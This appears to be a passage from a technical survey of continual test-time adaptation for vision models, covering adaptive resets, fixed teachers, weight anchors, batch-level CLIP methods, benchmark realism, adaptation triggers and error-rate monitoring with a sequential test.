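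4. If it doesn't reset, it updates the average to $\bar{\mathcal{C}}_t = \mu\,\bar{\mathcal{C}}_{t-1} + (1-\mu)\,\mathcal{C}_t$.

Suppose the minimum share $r_0$ is 0.1, the scale $\lambda_r$ is 0.5 and the concentration exceeds its average by 0.8 (all invented values). Then $r_t$ is 0.5, and ASR undoes the adaptation in the last eight layers of a 15-layer network. It starts at the output because earlier research found that wrong labels damage the layers nearest the output first.

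ASR still works partly like a timer, because it can reset a healthy model once enough batches have passed. Suppose the running average starts at −4, a healthy model's batches have concentrations near −6, and $\mu$ is 0.995. After 600 batches, the gap of 2 shrinks to $2 \times 0.995^{600} \approx 0.1$, and an ordinary batch at −5.9 can then trigger a reset. This may not be a serious drawback, since accuracy improved when Lim and colleagues lowered the threshold so that more resets occurred with no sign of collapse. They argue that an update from a batch with very uneven predictions is worth interrupting even if the model is sound.

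The running average also prevents repeated resets when cars dominate for hours on a motorway, because it rises along with the concentration. On a stream of 750,000 images, ASR scored 49.5% when the classes were well mixed and 49.1% when they arrived in uneven runs.

The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on CCC with two base methods. One of them, ROID, already has a mild anchor because it continually mixes the adapted weights with the source weights.

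| Method | CCC-Easy (%) | CCC-Medium (%) | CCC-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EATA without its penalty | 43.24 | 19.03 | 0.32 |
| The same, with regular full resets | 49.47 | 39.42 | 9.77 |
| The same, with ASR | 51.20 | 41.88 | 17.10 |
| ROID | 49.88 | 40.47 | 12.48 |
| ROID with regular full resets | 49.69 | 40.05 | 15.41 |
| ROID with ASR | 51.41 | 42.80 | 22.21 |

The reported improvement of 44.12% on CCC-Hard is relative. Accuracy rose from 15.41% to 22.21%, a gain of 6.8 points, and the model still mislabels more than three in four images. Lim and colleagues chose ASR's settings on a small part of one CCC-Hard stream, so those settings should work best at this difficulty level.

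With ViT-B/16, ASR's advantage over regular resets on CCC-Hard was smaller (28.09% versus 25.72%). Another method, REM, did better than ASR on the easy and medium levels but worse than the unadapted model on the hard one.

Tests on one CCC-Hard stream suggest the partial reset matters a great deal. Accuracy was 21.36% with the complete method and 15.99% when every reset covered the whole model. Replacing the trigger with a fixed interval gave 17.16%. However, that interval was 20,000 updates, twenty times as long as RDumb's, so the comparison exaggerates the value of choosing when to reset. A fairer test kept RDumb's usual interval and gave each corruption a random duration. On the hard level in that test, ROID scored 16.51% alone, 15.99% with regular resets and 21.56% with ASR.

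### How an averaged teacher loses the source model

CoTTA and many later methods train a student on targets from an averaged teacher. At each step, the teacher keeps a share $\beta$ of its own weights and takes the rest from the student:

$$\theta'_n = \beta\,\theta'_{n-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_n$$

Here $\theta'_n$ is the teacher after $n$ steps and $\theta_n$ the student. Substituting the same rule for $\theta'_{n-1}$, then for $\theta'_{n-2}$, and so on back to the source weights $\theta_0$ gives

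$$\theta'_n = \beta^n\,\theta_0 + (1-\beta)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta^{\,n-i}\,\theta_i$$

After $n$ steps, the source model's share of the teacher's weights is $\beta^n$. With the usual $\beta = 0.999$, that share is 0.37 after 1,000 steps and 0.00005 after 10,000. If a camera takes ten images a second and each batch holds 64, 10,000 steps take less than 18 hours, so by the next day the teacher is almost entirely an average of earlier students. A $\beta$ of 0.9999 makes the decline ten times slower but doesn't stop it.

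A tiny $\beta^n$ does not by itself make the teacher bad. If $\delta_i$ is the student's displacement from the source weights at step $i$, so that $\theta_i = \theta_0 + \delta_i$, the formula becomes

$$\theta'_n = \theta_0 + (1-\beta)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta^{\,n-i}\,\delta_i$$

The teacher stays near the source model as long as the student does. If wrong targets move the student, the teacher follows and then supplies worse targets. Averaging slows this loop, but the formula doesn't limit how large $\delta_i$ can become. CoTTA randomly restores weights, which pulls the student back, but it still performed worse than the unadapted model on CCC.

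### Keeping the teacher fixed

Setting $\beta = 1$ keeps the teacher at the source weights. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) tested this change in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* with two training losses and no other protection. The consistency loss, taken from CoTTA, trains the student to match the teacher's predictions on altered copies of each image. The contrastive loss pulls together the feature vectors of two altered views of the same image and pushes apart those of different images. The table gives the student's accuracy.

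| Loss | Teacher | ImageNet-C, once (%) | ImageNet-C, 20 times (%) | CCC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | None | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Consistency | Averaged | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Consistency | Fixed | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive | Averaged | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Contrastive | Fixed | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |

After one pass through ImageNet-C, adapting with a consistency loss gives nearly the same results whether the teacher is averaged or fixed. After 20 passes, the model is 10 points worse than with no adaptation if the teacher is averaged, but 13 points better if it is fixed.

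The team then put fixed teachers into four complete methods, including CoTTA, and ran them on five long streams with two batch sizes. Accuracy fell at least a point below the source model in 21 of the 40 tests with averaged teachers, compared with three of the 40 with fixed teachers, all with small batches.

None of the networks in these experiments was a foundation model. The ImageNet results come from ResNet-50 and the CIFAR-10 results from a WideResNet, both with batch normalization. Sójka and colleagues also tested several other networks, including an ordinary ViT-B/16. For the ViT, they used labels to find the best learning rate for each method. Fixing the teacher then raised accuracy by about 2 points for two methods and lowered it by 1 to 2 points for the other two. The averaged teachers also remained more accurate than the source model. So a well-chosen learning rate was enough to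 prevent collapse with this transformer, though that rate would be hard to find without labels.

A high learning rate can still hurt accuracy when the teacher is fixed. At ten times the default rate, replacing an averaged teacher with a fixed one raised CoTTA's accuracy on the repeated ImageNet-C stream from 4.1% to 25.7%, but raised that of another method, RoTTA, from 0.2% to only 4.1%.

In the same study, resets often protected models better than fixed teachers did. With batches of 64, the reset method RDumb averaged 53.3% over the five streams, while the best fixed-teacher method averaged 50.4%. On CCC, RDumb scored 37.0% and none of the four fixed-teacher methods exceeded 26.3%. With batches of ten, however, the best fixed-teacher method averaged 48.8% and RDumb 46.2%. The methods also use different losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the anchor.

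### Where a fixed teacher's errors set the limit

Copying a fixed teacher can correct some of its mistakes. Suppose that the student can't tell the images in some group apart, and let $\bar q_k$ be the teacher's average probability for class $k$ over the group. The cross-entropy

$$-\sum_k \bar q_k \log p_k$$

is smallest when the student's prediction $p$ equals $\bar q$. The student therefore gives every image in the group the class that the teacher favours on average, much like a majority vote within a cluster. Random errors cancel out, and consistent ones become the student's rule.

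In the fixed-teacher experiments, the consistency loss removed almost none of the teacher's errors. The fixed teacher recalculates its batch normalization statistics for every batch, so it is effectively the source model with new statistics. Sójka and colleagues measured that model at 31.4% on the repeated ImageNet-C stream and 27.3% on CCC, while the students scored 31.3% and 27.2%. The fixed teacher prevented collapse, but the new statistics could have produced all of the gain over the source model without any training.

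With the contrastive loss, the student outperformed its fixed teacher by 5.5 points on repeated ImageNet-C and 4.5 on CCC. This loss compares feature vectors instead of copying labels, so the student isn't trained directly on the teacher's wrong answers. A student can therefore improve on a fixed teacher if it learns something other than the teacher's predictions.

### Limiting how far weights can move

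EATA's penalty allows learning but makes it costly to change weights that matter for ordinary images. Suppose the entropy loss pushes a weight with constant force $g$. A penalty $\lambda\,\omega\,(\theta-\theta_0)^2$ pulls it back with force $2\lambda\omega(\theta-\theta_0)$, and the two balance at

$$\theta - \theta_0 = \frac{g}{2\lambda\omega}$$

A weight with a hundredth of the importance $\omega$ moves 100 times as far. EATA measures importance before adaptation starts, so it gives little protection to a weight that hardly affects clear images but matters a lot in fog.

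The penalty also slows adaptation. On a stream of 750,000 images, EATA scored 2 points lower with it than without it, which Press and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of satisfying two losses at once. It is unclear how well the penalty protects the model over long streams. With ResNet-50 on CCC-Hard, EATA scored 8.7% in Press and colleagues' tests but 0.82% when Lim and colleagues ran it again.

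ASR includes a penalty of the same form, but it pulls important weights towards an average of earlier adapted weights, which helps restore useful learning after a reset. Its strength is proportional to $\phi^2$, where $\phi$ is the share of images on which the current and source models disagree. If they disagree on half the images, the penalty has a quarter of its full strength. Measuring $\phi$ requires running the source model on every image. In an ablation on CCC-Hard, removing this penalty lowered accuracy from 21.36% to 20.18%, a much smaller drop than resetting the whole model caused.

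Another way to limit movement is to allow only certain directions. Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Golden Subspace*, start from a linear classifier that multiplies an image's feature vector $f$ by a matrix $W$ to get one score per class. To change the scores by $\Delta y$, the smallest change in the features is

$$\Delta f = W^{+}\Delta y,$$

where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$. This change always lies in the space spanned by the rows of $W$. If the features are three numbers and the scores depend only on the first two, for example, changing the third can't correct a label.

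Their method, GOLD, finds 64 directions and learns one scale for each. With the directions as the columns of $V$ and the scales in $S$, it replaces $f$ by

$$f + V\big(S \odot V^\top f\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. GOLD starts from the directions in $W$ and updates them from images with confident predictions. The restriction is looser than the formula suggests, because GOLD also trains the normalization layers' scales and shifts. It has other anchors as well, including the average feature vector of each class, which engineers compute from the labelled training images before deployment.

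Lai and colleagues ran GOLD through the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C ten times in a row, and its average error was 14.15%, compared with 14.1% for a single pass. The rival methods barely changed either. CoTTA's error was 16.2% after one pass and 16.21% over ten. In the fixed-teacher study, however, CoTTA averaged only 56.0% accuracy (44% error) over 20 passes through the same benchmark. The two teams used different batch sizes, among other differences in settings. GOLD's test was evidently too easy to show whether a small subspace prevents collapse.

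The results show that small updates can be enough. GOLD trains less than 0.4% of the parameters, yet in a driving simulator it raised mIoU from 58.4 to 61.8 as day turned to night and from 52.8 to 57.1 as fog formed, slightly more than CoTTA did in both cases. In rain, GOLD lowered mIoU from 71.8 to 71.0. On a 100-class benchmark, it needed about half as much memory as CoTTA and less than a fifth of the computation.

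### Text prototypes over repeated passes

Fixed text prototypes can also anchor a model if the image vectors stay close to them. DAF, from Doloriel and colleagues, keeps them close by penalizing movement away from the prototype that the source model chose for each image patch. Its other loss keeps the predictions spread over several classes.

The team tested DAF on a CLIP-based segmentation model, using Cityscapes street scenes under 15 corruptions. They repeated the corruptions several times without resetting the model, either in the same order or in a new order each time. DAF can be used with either Tent or MLMP, an entropy method for segmentation.

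| Method | New order, pass 1 (mIoU) | New order, pass 2 | New order, pass 3 | Same order, pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 17.8 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Tent | 5.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| MLMP | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| SAR | 16.2 | 15.9 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| DAF with Tent | 19.0 | 19.0 | 18.8 | 18.5 |
| DAF with MLMP | 18.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 | 17.6 |

DAF prevented the collapse of Tent and MLMP, but its gains over the source model were small. In the fixed order, the performance of DAF with MLMP fell slightly in each pass after the second and ended just below the source model, although the paper's text describes it as staying above the source model. The slow decline doesn't look like collapse, but five passes are too few to show where it would end.

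The gain was much larger on aerial images of rural and urban areas. DAF with MLMP scored 31.8 in the first pass and 31.3 in the fifth, compared with 22.7 for the source model, while MLMP alone fell to 4.9. The anchor helped less on corrupted underwater images, where DAF with MLMP scored 11.9, below the source model's 19.6, though that test set has only 110 images.

DAF needs both of its losses. On corrupted photographs with 20 classes, the source model scored 54.4 and MLMP 9.7. Adding only the loss that spreads predictions gave 44.4, and adding only the text anchor gave 39.1. Adding both gave 63.4.

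Text also seems to make a better anchor than the source model's features alone. When Doloriel and colleagues replaced the text anchor with a penalty on any change in the feature vectors, the score on these photographs was 51.7 with change measured by angle and 40.8 with change measured by distance, compared with 62.7 for DAF. A plain penalty also discourages changes that bring a patch closer to the right prototype. For vectors of length one, however, angle and distance measure almost the same thing, so the 11-point gap probably reflects the strength of the penalty, which could also explain some of DAF's lead.

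Running the source model adds a forward pass for every image. With Tent, this raised the time per corruption from 48.4 to 69.4 seconds. With MLMP, DAF reduced the total time because it skipped the backward pass for images whose features had hardly changed.

### A frozen foundation model as the teacher

The teacher can also be a different, larger model. A car might run a small network that adapts during use, while a frozen vision-language model supplies its training targets. The small network learns to reproduce the large model's class probabilities, a process called distillation. The operator's class names define the teacher's labels, and updates to the small network can't change them.

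A larger teacher differs from a frozen copy of the source model because it can make different mistakes from the small network being adapted. If fog makes the small network mistake distant pedestrians for cyclists, its frozen copy does the same, but a larger teacher with more varied pretraining may recognize the pedestrians. The Proteus networks, which learned from DINOv2 before deployment, show that a student can acquire much of a foundation model's robustness from ordinary ImageNet photographs. Adapting during a storm is harder because the teacher has to label the storm images correctly.

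This approach is limited by the outside model's accuracy. In Sheng and colleagues' benchmark, SigLIP lost accuracy on shifted images when the weaker CLIP guided its updates. A mid-sized CLIP model would also give poor guidance under severe noise and blur, where it mislabels about three in four images. Operators should therefore compare the two models' accuracy on labelled images from difficult conditions before using one to train the other.

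A large teacher may also be too slow for the car's computer. If it takes half a second per image and the camera records ten images a second, it can label at most one in five. That may be enough for training, since neighbouring frames are very similar. The small network can still make every prediction on time. The teacher could instead run on a remote server if the car has a connection.

### Whether strong anchors prevent learning

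Tying a model to its source can limit how much it learns about new conditions, as the fixed-teacher study shows. On ImageNet-C repeated 20 times, CoTTA reached 52.8% accuracy with its averaged teacher, the best result of any method there, but only 35.4% with a fixed teacher. On ImageNet-R, switching to the fixed teacher lowered its accuracy from 50.5% to 39.5%. Sójka and colleagues accept that the fixed teacher constrained the student too much.

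Some of the 52.8% may come from seeing the same corrupted images 20 times, which would not happen to a car even if it drove the same road every day. Lim and colleagues tested CoTTA on a stream about half as long, in which each corrupted image appears once, and it scored 35.5%. When they repeated four severe corruptions 20 times, its accuracy rose from 18.8% in the first round to 37.2% in the last.

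CoTTA was also losing old abilities while its accuracy was high. Sójka and colleagues measured the share of images that the source model had labelled correctly but the adapted model got wrong. This share grew with every repetition under CoTTA and stayed constant with a fixed teacher. When they slowed the teacher's averaging to $\beta = 0.9999$ in another test, CoTTA did better than with a fixed teacher over 20 repetitions but far worse over 100. On CCC, CoTTA reached 8.3% accuracy with the ordinary averaged teacher and 26.3% with the fixed one. An averaged teacher can work better on a short stream, but an operator may not know how long the stream will be.

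Partial resets preserve more of what the model has learned than full resets do. In the test with four repeated corruptions, ROID with regular full resets scored 35.6% in the first round and 35.8% in the twentieth. With ASR's partial resets, its score rose from 35.7% to 43.0%. Repeated images may also have contributed to this gain, but both versions saw the same images, so the difference favours partial resets.

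An operator can also move the anchor if people label some images first. After a month of fog, staff could compare the adapted model with the source model on labelled foggy and clear images. If the adapted model is better in fog and no worse in clear weather, it can become the new source model for later resets. Replacing the source model every month without labels would bring back the averaged teacher's problem, because each new anchor would carry over the errors of the last.

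## How far test streams resemble real deployment

In deployment, the appearance of images, the frequency of classes and the definitions of labels can all change at the same time. During a month of fog, fewer people cycle, and those who do wear lights and heavy coats, so the class "cyclist" becomes rarer and looks different. In the same month, the operator may start counting delivery robots as vehicles. Standard tests separate these changes. On ImageNet-C, for example, a method is usually tested on one synthetic corruption after another, with 50 images of every class in random order and label definitions that stay fixed.

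Maharana and colleagues also list conditional shift, in which class frequencies stay the same but the appearance of a class, $p(x \mid y)$, changes. Their example is a "car" class that consists mostly of sedans in training and mostly of trucks in deployment. Whether a pickup truck counts as a car depends on the operator's definition, so an apparent change in appearance may be a disagreement about what the class means. Their survey covers only methods for appearance shift.

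Medical screening, the survey's example of label shift, shows why mixed shifts are difficult to handle. A hospital may train a model on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients, then use it in a region where most of the people screened have the disease. The best label for an ambiguous scan can then change even though the definition of the disease stays the same. If the region's clinics also use a different scanner and the model reports more disease, we can't tell from unlabelled scans alone how much of the increase comes from the patients and how much from the scanner.

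### Streams in which classes arrive in runs

Huang and colleagues imitate the long runs of one class found in video by dividing TTABC's test streams into time slots. For each class, they draw one random share per slot from a Dirichlet distribution and spread the images of that class accordingly. A parameter $\alpha$ controls how even the shares are. With $T$ slots, two images of the same class land in the same slot with probability

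$$\frac{\alpha+1}{T\alpha+1}$$

With ten slots, this value is 0.11 for $\alpha = 10$, close to the 0.10 of a well-mixed stream, and rises to 0.55 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.92 for $\alpha = 0.01$. In the most extreme version, the separate-class stream, all the images of one class appear before the next class begins. These streams change only the order of the images, so they isolate the effect of class frequency, much as ImageNet-C isolates the effect of appearance.

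Most methods in TTABC stayed close to unadapted CLIP on such streams, and they did worse as runs of same-class images grew longer. They did not collapse, probably because CLIP's knowledge of the classes comes from text and does not depend on the stream. But they also failed to use earlier images in a run to help classify the next one, which probably shows a lorry if the last 50 all did.

Zanella and colleagues ran a similar test on 11 datasets, with a mid-sized CLIP model and batches of 128 images. Unadapted CLIP averages 65.2% whatever the order.

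| Runs of the same class | Tent (%) | TDA (%) | DMN (%) | StatA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 65.8 | 67.7 | 67.2 | 67.0 |
| Medium | 65.5 | 67.1 | 66.5 | 68.9 |
| Long | 65.3 | 66.8 | 66.3 | 69.5 |
| Separate classes | 64.5 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 69.1 |

Tent's average hides a loss of 11.3 points on satellite images in the separate-class stream. StatA, the team's own method, is the only one that gains from longer runs. It labels a whole batch together:

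1. It starts from CLIP's predictions.
2. For each class $k$, it takes the average vector $v_k$ of the images currently assigned to that class and mixes it with the text prototype $t_k$:
$$\mu_k = \beta_k v_k + (1-\beta_k)\,t_k, \qquad \beta_k = \frac{n_k}{n_k + \alpha}$$
Here $n_k$ is the number of images assigned to the class and $\alpha$, now the strength of the pull towards the text, is 1. StatA also estimates how widely the images spread around this centre.
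3. It relabels each image by combining CLIP's original prediction, the fit to each class's distribution, and the current labels of similar images in the batch.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the labels settle.

In a motorway batch with 90 cars, one pedestrian and no cyclists, $\beta$ is 0.99 for "car", 0.5 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "cyclist". The centre for "car" follows the images, while the centre for "cyclist" stays at its text prototype, so a class missing from the batch can't drift.

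Runs help in the relabelling step, which multiplies CLIP's probability for each class by $e^s$, where $s$ is the image's total similarity to images with that label. For example, CLIP gave the foggy pedestrian a probability of 0.265 for "pedestrian" and 0.721 for "cyclist". Three similar images labelled "pedestrian", with similarities of 0.8 each, give $s = 2.4$ for that class, and one labelled "cyclist", with a similarity of 0.7, gives $s = 0.7$. If both classes' distributions fit the image equally well, the probability of "pedestrian" rises to about 0.67. If CLIP had mislabelled those three neighbours, the same step would have strengthened the mistake.

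Balanced tests can be misleading. TransCLIP, which shares most of StatA's formula but lacks its pull towards the text, averaged 70.3% when it received each dataset whole, with every class present. On batches of 64 images containing one to four classes, it averaged 38.9%, 26 points below unadapted CLIP. StatA scored 69.9% and 70.4% in the same two tests, so an operator who had seen only the balanced test would have picked TransCLIP.

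StatA's pull has a fixed strength, which does not suit every batch. Zanella and colleagues found that a stronger pull improved ImageNet accuracy by a further 10% or so when a batch of 64 held at most five classes, while batches with many classes sometimes favoured a weaker one. An operator doesn't know how many classes the next batch will contain. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction*, therefore adjust the strength automatically. Their method, MOON, gives each image the weight

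$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln K},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of its prediction and $K$ the number of classes. In the three-class example, a clear pedestrian with an entropy of 0.09 counts for 0.92 and the foggy one for 0.41, so uncertain images move the class centres less. A second adjustment holds back classes that appear to be absent from the batch. MOON also replaces StatA's bell curves with a distribution over directions, which suits CLIP's vectors because they all have length one. Confident mistakes still keep most of their weight.

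Huang and colleagues report that StatA reached 53.51% and MOON 71.02% in TTABC's separate-class stream, but they don't name the dataset. StatA scored 71.7% on ordinary ImageNet in its designers' own separate-class test, so TTABC's stream was probably built from harder images. Two of TTABC's creators also designed MOON, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Methods that label a batch together also have to wait for it to fill. A camera that takes ten images a second needs 12.8 seconds to collect 128. The computation takes only about 0.1 seconds for 1,000 images once CLIP has processed them. StatA and MOON are therefore better suited to satellite images, which often arrive as many patches of one area, than to emergency braking.

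The difficulty of the first images has a smaller effect. Huang and colleagues sorted streams by the entropy of CLIP's predictions and compared four memory methods. On ImageNet-A, TDA scored 49.51% when the easy images came first and 48.11% when the hard ones did. The largest difference was 1.7 points, for ECALP on photographs of food. Installing a camera during a storm may therefore reduce accuracy a little, but these methods still work.

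### Real weather and real places

In *Continual Adaptation of Vision Foundational Models for Semantic Segmentation in Adverse Weather*, Jangamreddy, Baktashmotlagh and Arora (2026) tested SegBridge on ACDC and other driving datasets. SegBridge adapts a segmentation model built from DINOv2 and Mask2Former. The model's decoder, Mask2Former, proposes a set of masks from 100 learned queries and gives each mask class probabilities.

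Jangamreddy and colleagues point out that many test-time methods don't fit a model that combines DINOv2 with Mask2Former. These methods typically recalculate batch normalization statistics, which DINOv2 doesn't have, and require the output of an ordinary classifier, which Mask2Former doesn't produce. SAR and DeYO can avoid the normalization problem by updating layer normalization instead. The output problem is harder to solve because an entropy loss for one list of class probabilities doesn't directly extend to 100 overlapping masks.

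SegBridge keeps DINOv2 frozen and learns prompts for the decoder. A small network selects among prompts specialized for different conditions, and detected edges help place the masks. A buffer of ten earlier samples limits forgetting. These additions have fewer than 2.3 million trainable parameters and add 0.13 seconds per image. Jangamreddy and colleagues consider this suitable for real-time driving, but at ten images a second, the added time alone is longer than the 0.1 seconds between frames.

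Each test stream runs through a dataset's four conditions in sequence and repeats the sequence ten times. The table gives the mean mIoU over the four conditions. SHIFT's images come from a driving simulator, while the other two datasets contain real images.

| Dataset | Without adaptation | SegBridge, round 1 | SegBridge, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 70.7 | 72.3 | 77.6 |
| C-Driving | 61.3 | 66.6 | 70.5 |
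| SHIFT | 64.2 | 66.1 | 70.7 |

The unadapted model scores the same in every round, so the rounds evidently repeat the same images. Round 1 is therefore the better guide to real use, and the gain in that round is about 2 points on two of the datasets and 5 on the third. On ACDC, SegBridge scored lower in the first round than the unadapted model in fog (69.5 against 70.6) and in snow (72.5 against 74.2). Jangamreddy and colleagues report an overall ACDC average of 77.9, which is higher than the figure for any round they print, so the single-round figures look more reliable.

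Comparisons with other methods reflect differences in the encoder more than in adaptation. The other methods started from two older models. On night images, the stronger of these scored 52.5 without adaptation, and CoTTA raised that score to 56.8 by the tenth round. The DINOv2 model scored 69.5 without adaptation.

The classes kept the same meaning in these tests because the annotators used one list throughout. Results were still worse for rare classes. After ten rounds on ACDC, SegBridge had an IoU of 93.2 for roads and 59.4 for traffic lights, and its designers also saw errors on traffic lights in unfamiliar YouTube videos.

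Wildlife cameras supply images in chronological order. Each camera stays in one place while the seasons, weather and local animals change, so appearance and class frequency change together. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) tests models along such timelines. Without adaptation, BioCLIP 2, a CLIP-type model for recognizing living things, exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 of 546 cameras but fell between 50% and 80% at another 162, so an average over all the cameras would describe few of them well. The operator of a new camera could label 100 varied images before deciding whether to adapt. At 80% accuracy, that sample gives a margin of error of about 8 points, which is enough to tell a good site from a bad one.

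The study also trains an oracle for each site, a model fine-tuned on labelled images from every period and tested on every period. The oracle is a reference for how much site-specific training could achieve, but no operator could have it in the first month because its training includes images taken later. Species names stay fixed, but the list of classes may not include an animal new to the area.

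The yearbook portraits from the research on gradual self-training cover a much longer period, but only with a small two-class classifier.

None of these experiments followed an adapting foundation model through months of service. For a fixed wildlife camera, replaying old images in order comes close to real deployment, because the model's predictions don't change what the camera records. Recorded video is a weaker substitute for driving, because the model's predictions affect how the car brakes and steers, and therefore what its cameras record next.

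Replays can also hide the delays caused by slow methods, because they wait for each update to finish. *Tempora* (2026) argues that tests should combine accuracy with a time penalty chosen to fit the deployment. At the speed measured in TTABC, TPS would have to skip more than half the images from a camera that takes ten a second, and a small gain in accuracy may not make up for the skipped images.

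### Adapting only when something has changed

A robot that moves from a corridor to a car park needs to adapt as it enters the car park, but it gains little from adapting again on every frame. *When to Adapt* (Antonazzi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for such moments that works with SemLA, a 2025 method. SemLA keeps a library of LoRA adapters, each trained with labels for one environment before deployment. For every frame, it picks the adapters whose training images have CLIP vectors most similar to the current frame's and merges them into a segmentation model. This takes 0.55 seconds per frame on the robot's computer.

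The detector replaces this repetition with three signals:

- **Visual change** compares each frame's CLIP vector with a running average. The signal fires after the difference has risen sharply and begun to fall again, which suggests that the robot has arrived somewhere new.
- **Adapter mismatch** measures the distance from recent frames to the nearest loaded adapter. It fires when this distance is more than twice what it was just after the last adaptation.
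- **New content** looks at the classes that the model predicts. It averages two numbers, the change in the overall mix of classes and the share of common classes that were absent from similar earlier scenes, and fires above 0.15. If the mix has changed by 0.06 and two of eight common classes are new, the average is 0.155 and the signal fires.

After the visual signal fires, either of the other two signals is enough to trigger adaptation. If the visual signal doesn't fire, both of the others must. A person walking up to the camera may set off the visual signal but is unlikely to set off either of the others, so adaptation probably won't start.

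Antonazzi and colleagues tested this on sequences of 16 environments that mixed indoor scenes with streets in different weather. They always removed the adapter trained on the current environment.

| When the system adapts | mIoU | Adaptations per environment |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 38.6 | 0 |
| When entropy changes | 38.4 | 0.3 |
| When average features jump | 41.8 | 0.5 |
| Every 120 frames | 43.9 | 4.3 |
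| When the three signals agree | 44.8 | 3.9 |
| Every frame | 46.2 | 518 |

The detector cut the number of adaptations by a factor of about 130 and lowered the score by 1.4 points. With a small model, the robot's computer processed 4.2 frames a second instead of 1.3. But a plain timer achieved 85% of the detector's gain over no adaptation. Antonazzi and colleagues call the timer unrealistic because they set its interval to match the detector's rate. Even so, an operator with a rough idea of how often conditions change could start with a timer. Entropy worked poorly as a trigger because one early peak could prevent later adaptations.

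The labels are less consistent in meaning here than in the driving tests. The benchmark merges the class lists of four datasets, so a model may name an object reasonably and still be marked wrong under the class list of the image's own dataset.

The team also took a robot's sensor around a university campus. They had to lower the mismatch threshold from 2.0 to 1.5 because images from the new sensor were far from every adapter, so the distance was already large just after each adaptation and never doubled. With the lower threshold, the visual signal fired 42 times in 2,735 frames, and the other signals confirmed 12 of these. An operator with a new camera could meet the same problem and mistake the lack of triggers for a sign that the model doesn't need to adapt. The campus recording lasted about nine minutes and had no accuracy figures, so it shows that the triggers were plausible but not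 that the labels improved.

### Monitoring the error rate

A change detector can't show whether the model is making more mistakes. It may fire on a harmless change, or fail to fire while the model's own updates slowly make its predictions worse in steady weather. People have to label some images to measure errors, and the operator needs a rule for detecting a rise in errors that remains valid over months of repeated testing. A weekly test at the usual 5% level would produce a false alarm about every 20 weeks.

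Sequential statistics offers a better rule. Suppose the operator tolerates an error rate of 10% and wants to notice a rise to 20%. Staff label one randomly chosen image from each hour of driving and keep a score that starts at 1. They multiply it by 0.20/0.10 = 2 after each error and by 0.80/0.90 ≈ 0.89 after each correct prediction. If the error rate is 10%, the average multiplier is

$$0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{8}{9} = 1,$$

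so the score doesn't grow on average. By a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring lasts. If the error rate rises to 20%, the logarithm of the score grows by about 0.044 per label, and an alarm comes after roughly 67 labels. At one label an hour that takes almost three days, and at ten an hour less than seven hours.

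A long healthy period delays detection because the score shrinks. After 100 labels at an error rate of 10%, the score is typically about 0.03, and it has to climb back before it can raise an alarm. The operator can fix this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but this weakens the guarantee. With an alarm level of 1,000, false alarms are then at least 1,000 labels apart on average. Detecting a rise in the error rate to 20% takes about 155 labels at that level.

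The rule still works when the weather, the class frequencies or the model changes, so it can be used with a model that adapts, but staff must choose images at random and label them correctly. If they label only images with uncertain predictions, the sample no longer represents the stream, and if they label consecutive frames, one misread pedestrian can look like ten separate errors. A low overall error rate can also hide failures on a rare class, so a car's operator would want a separate score for pedestrians.

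Entropy can't safely replace these labels, because its relation to accuracy can change. An operator who still monitors entropy should compute it with the frozen source model, because the updates can't lower that model's entropy.

### Images that someone has made to cause harm

A stream may contain images that a person has altered or staged to mislead the model. A frozen model may mislabel such an image, but its later predictions are unaffected. A model that adapts online may also store the image, or change its weights or class statistics, and then mislabel later genuine images. The person can cause this without access to the model, by putting something in front of the camera. In Sheng and colleagues' benchmark, altered images in the stream lowered TDA's score on unaltered satellite images by about ten points. Episodic methods avoid this spread. Online methods can reduce it by limiting how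 much any one image or source can change the model, by resetting the model, and by checking each updated model on a small set of trusted labelled images before it replaces the previous one. These precautions also slow adaptation to genuine images of a new condition, which may look just as unusual as the misleading ones.
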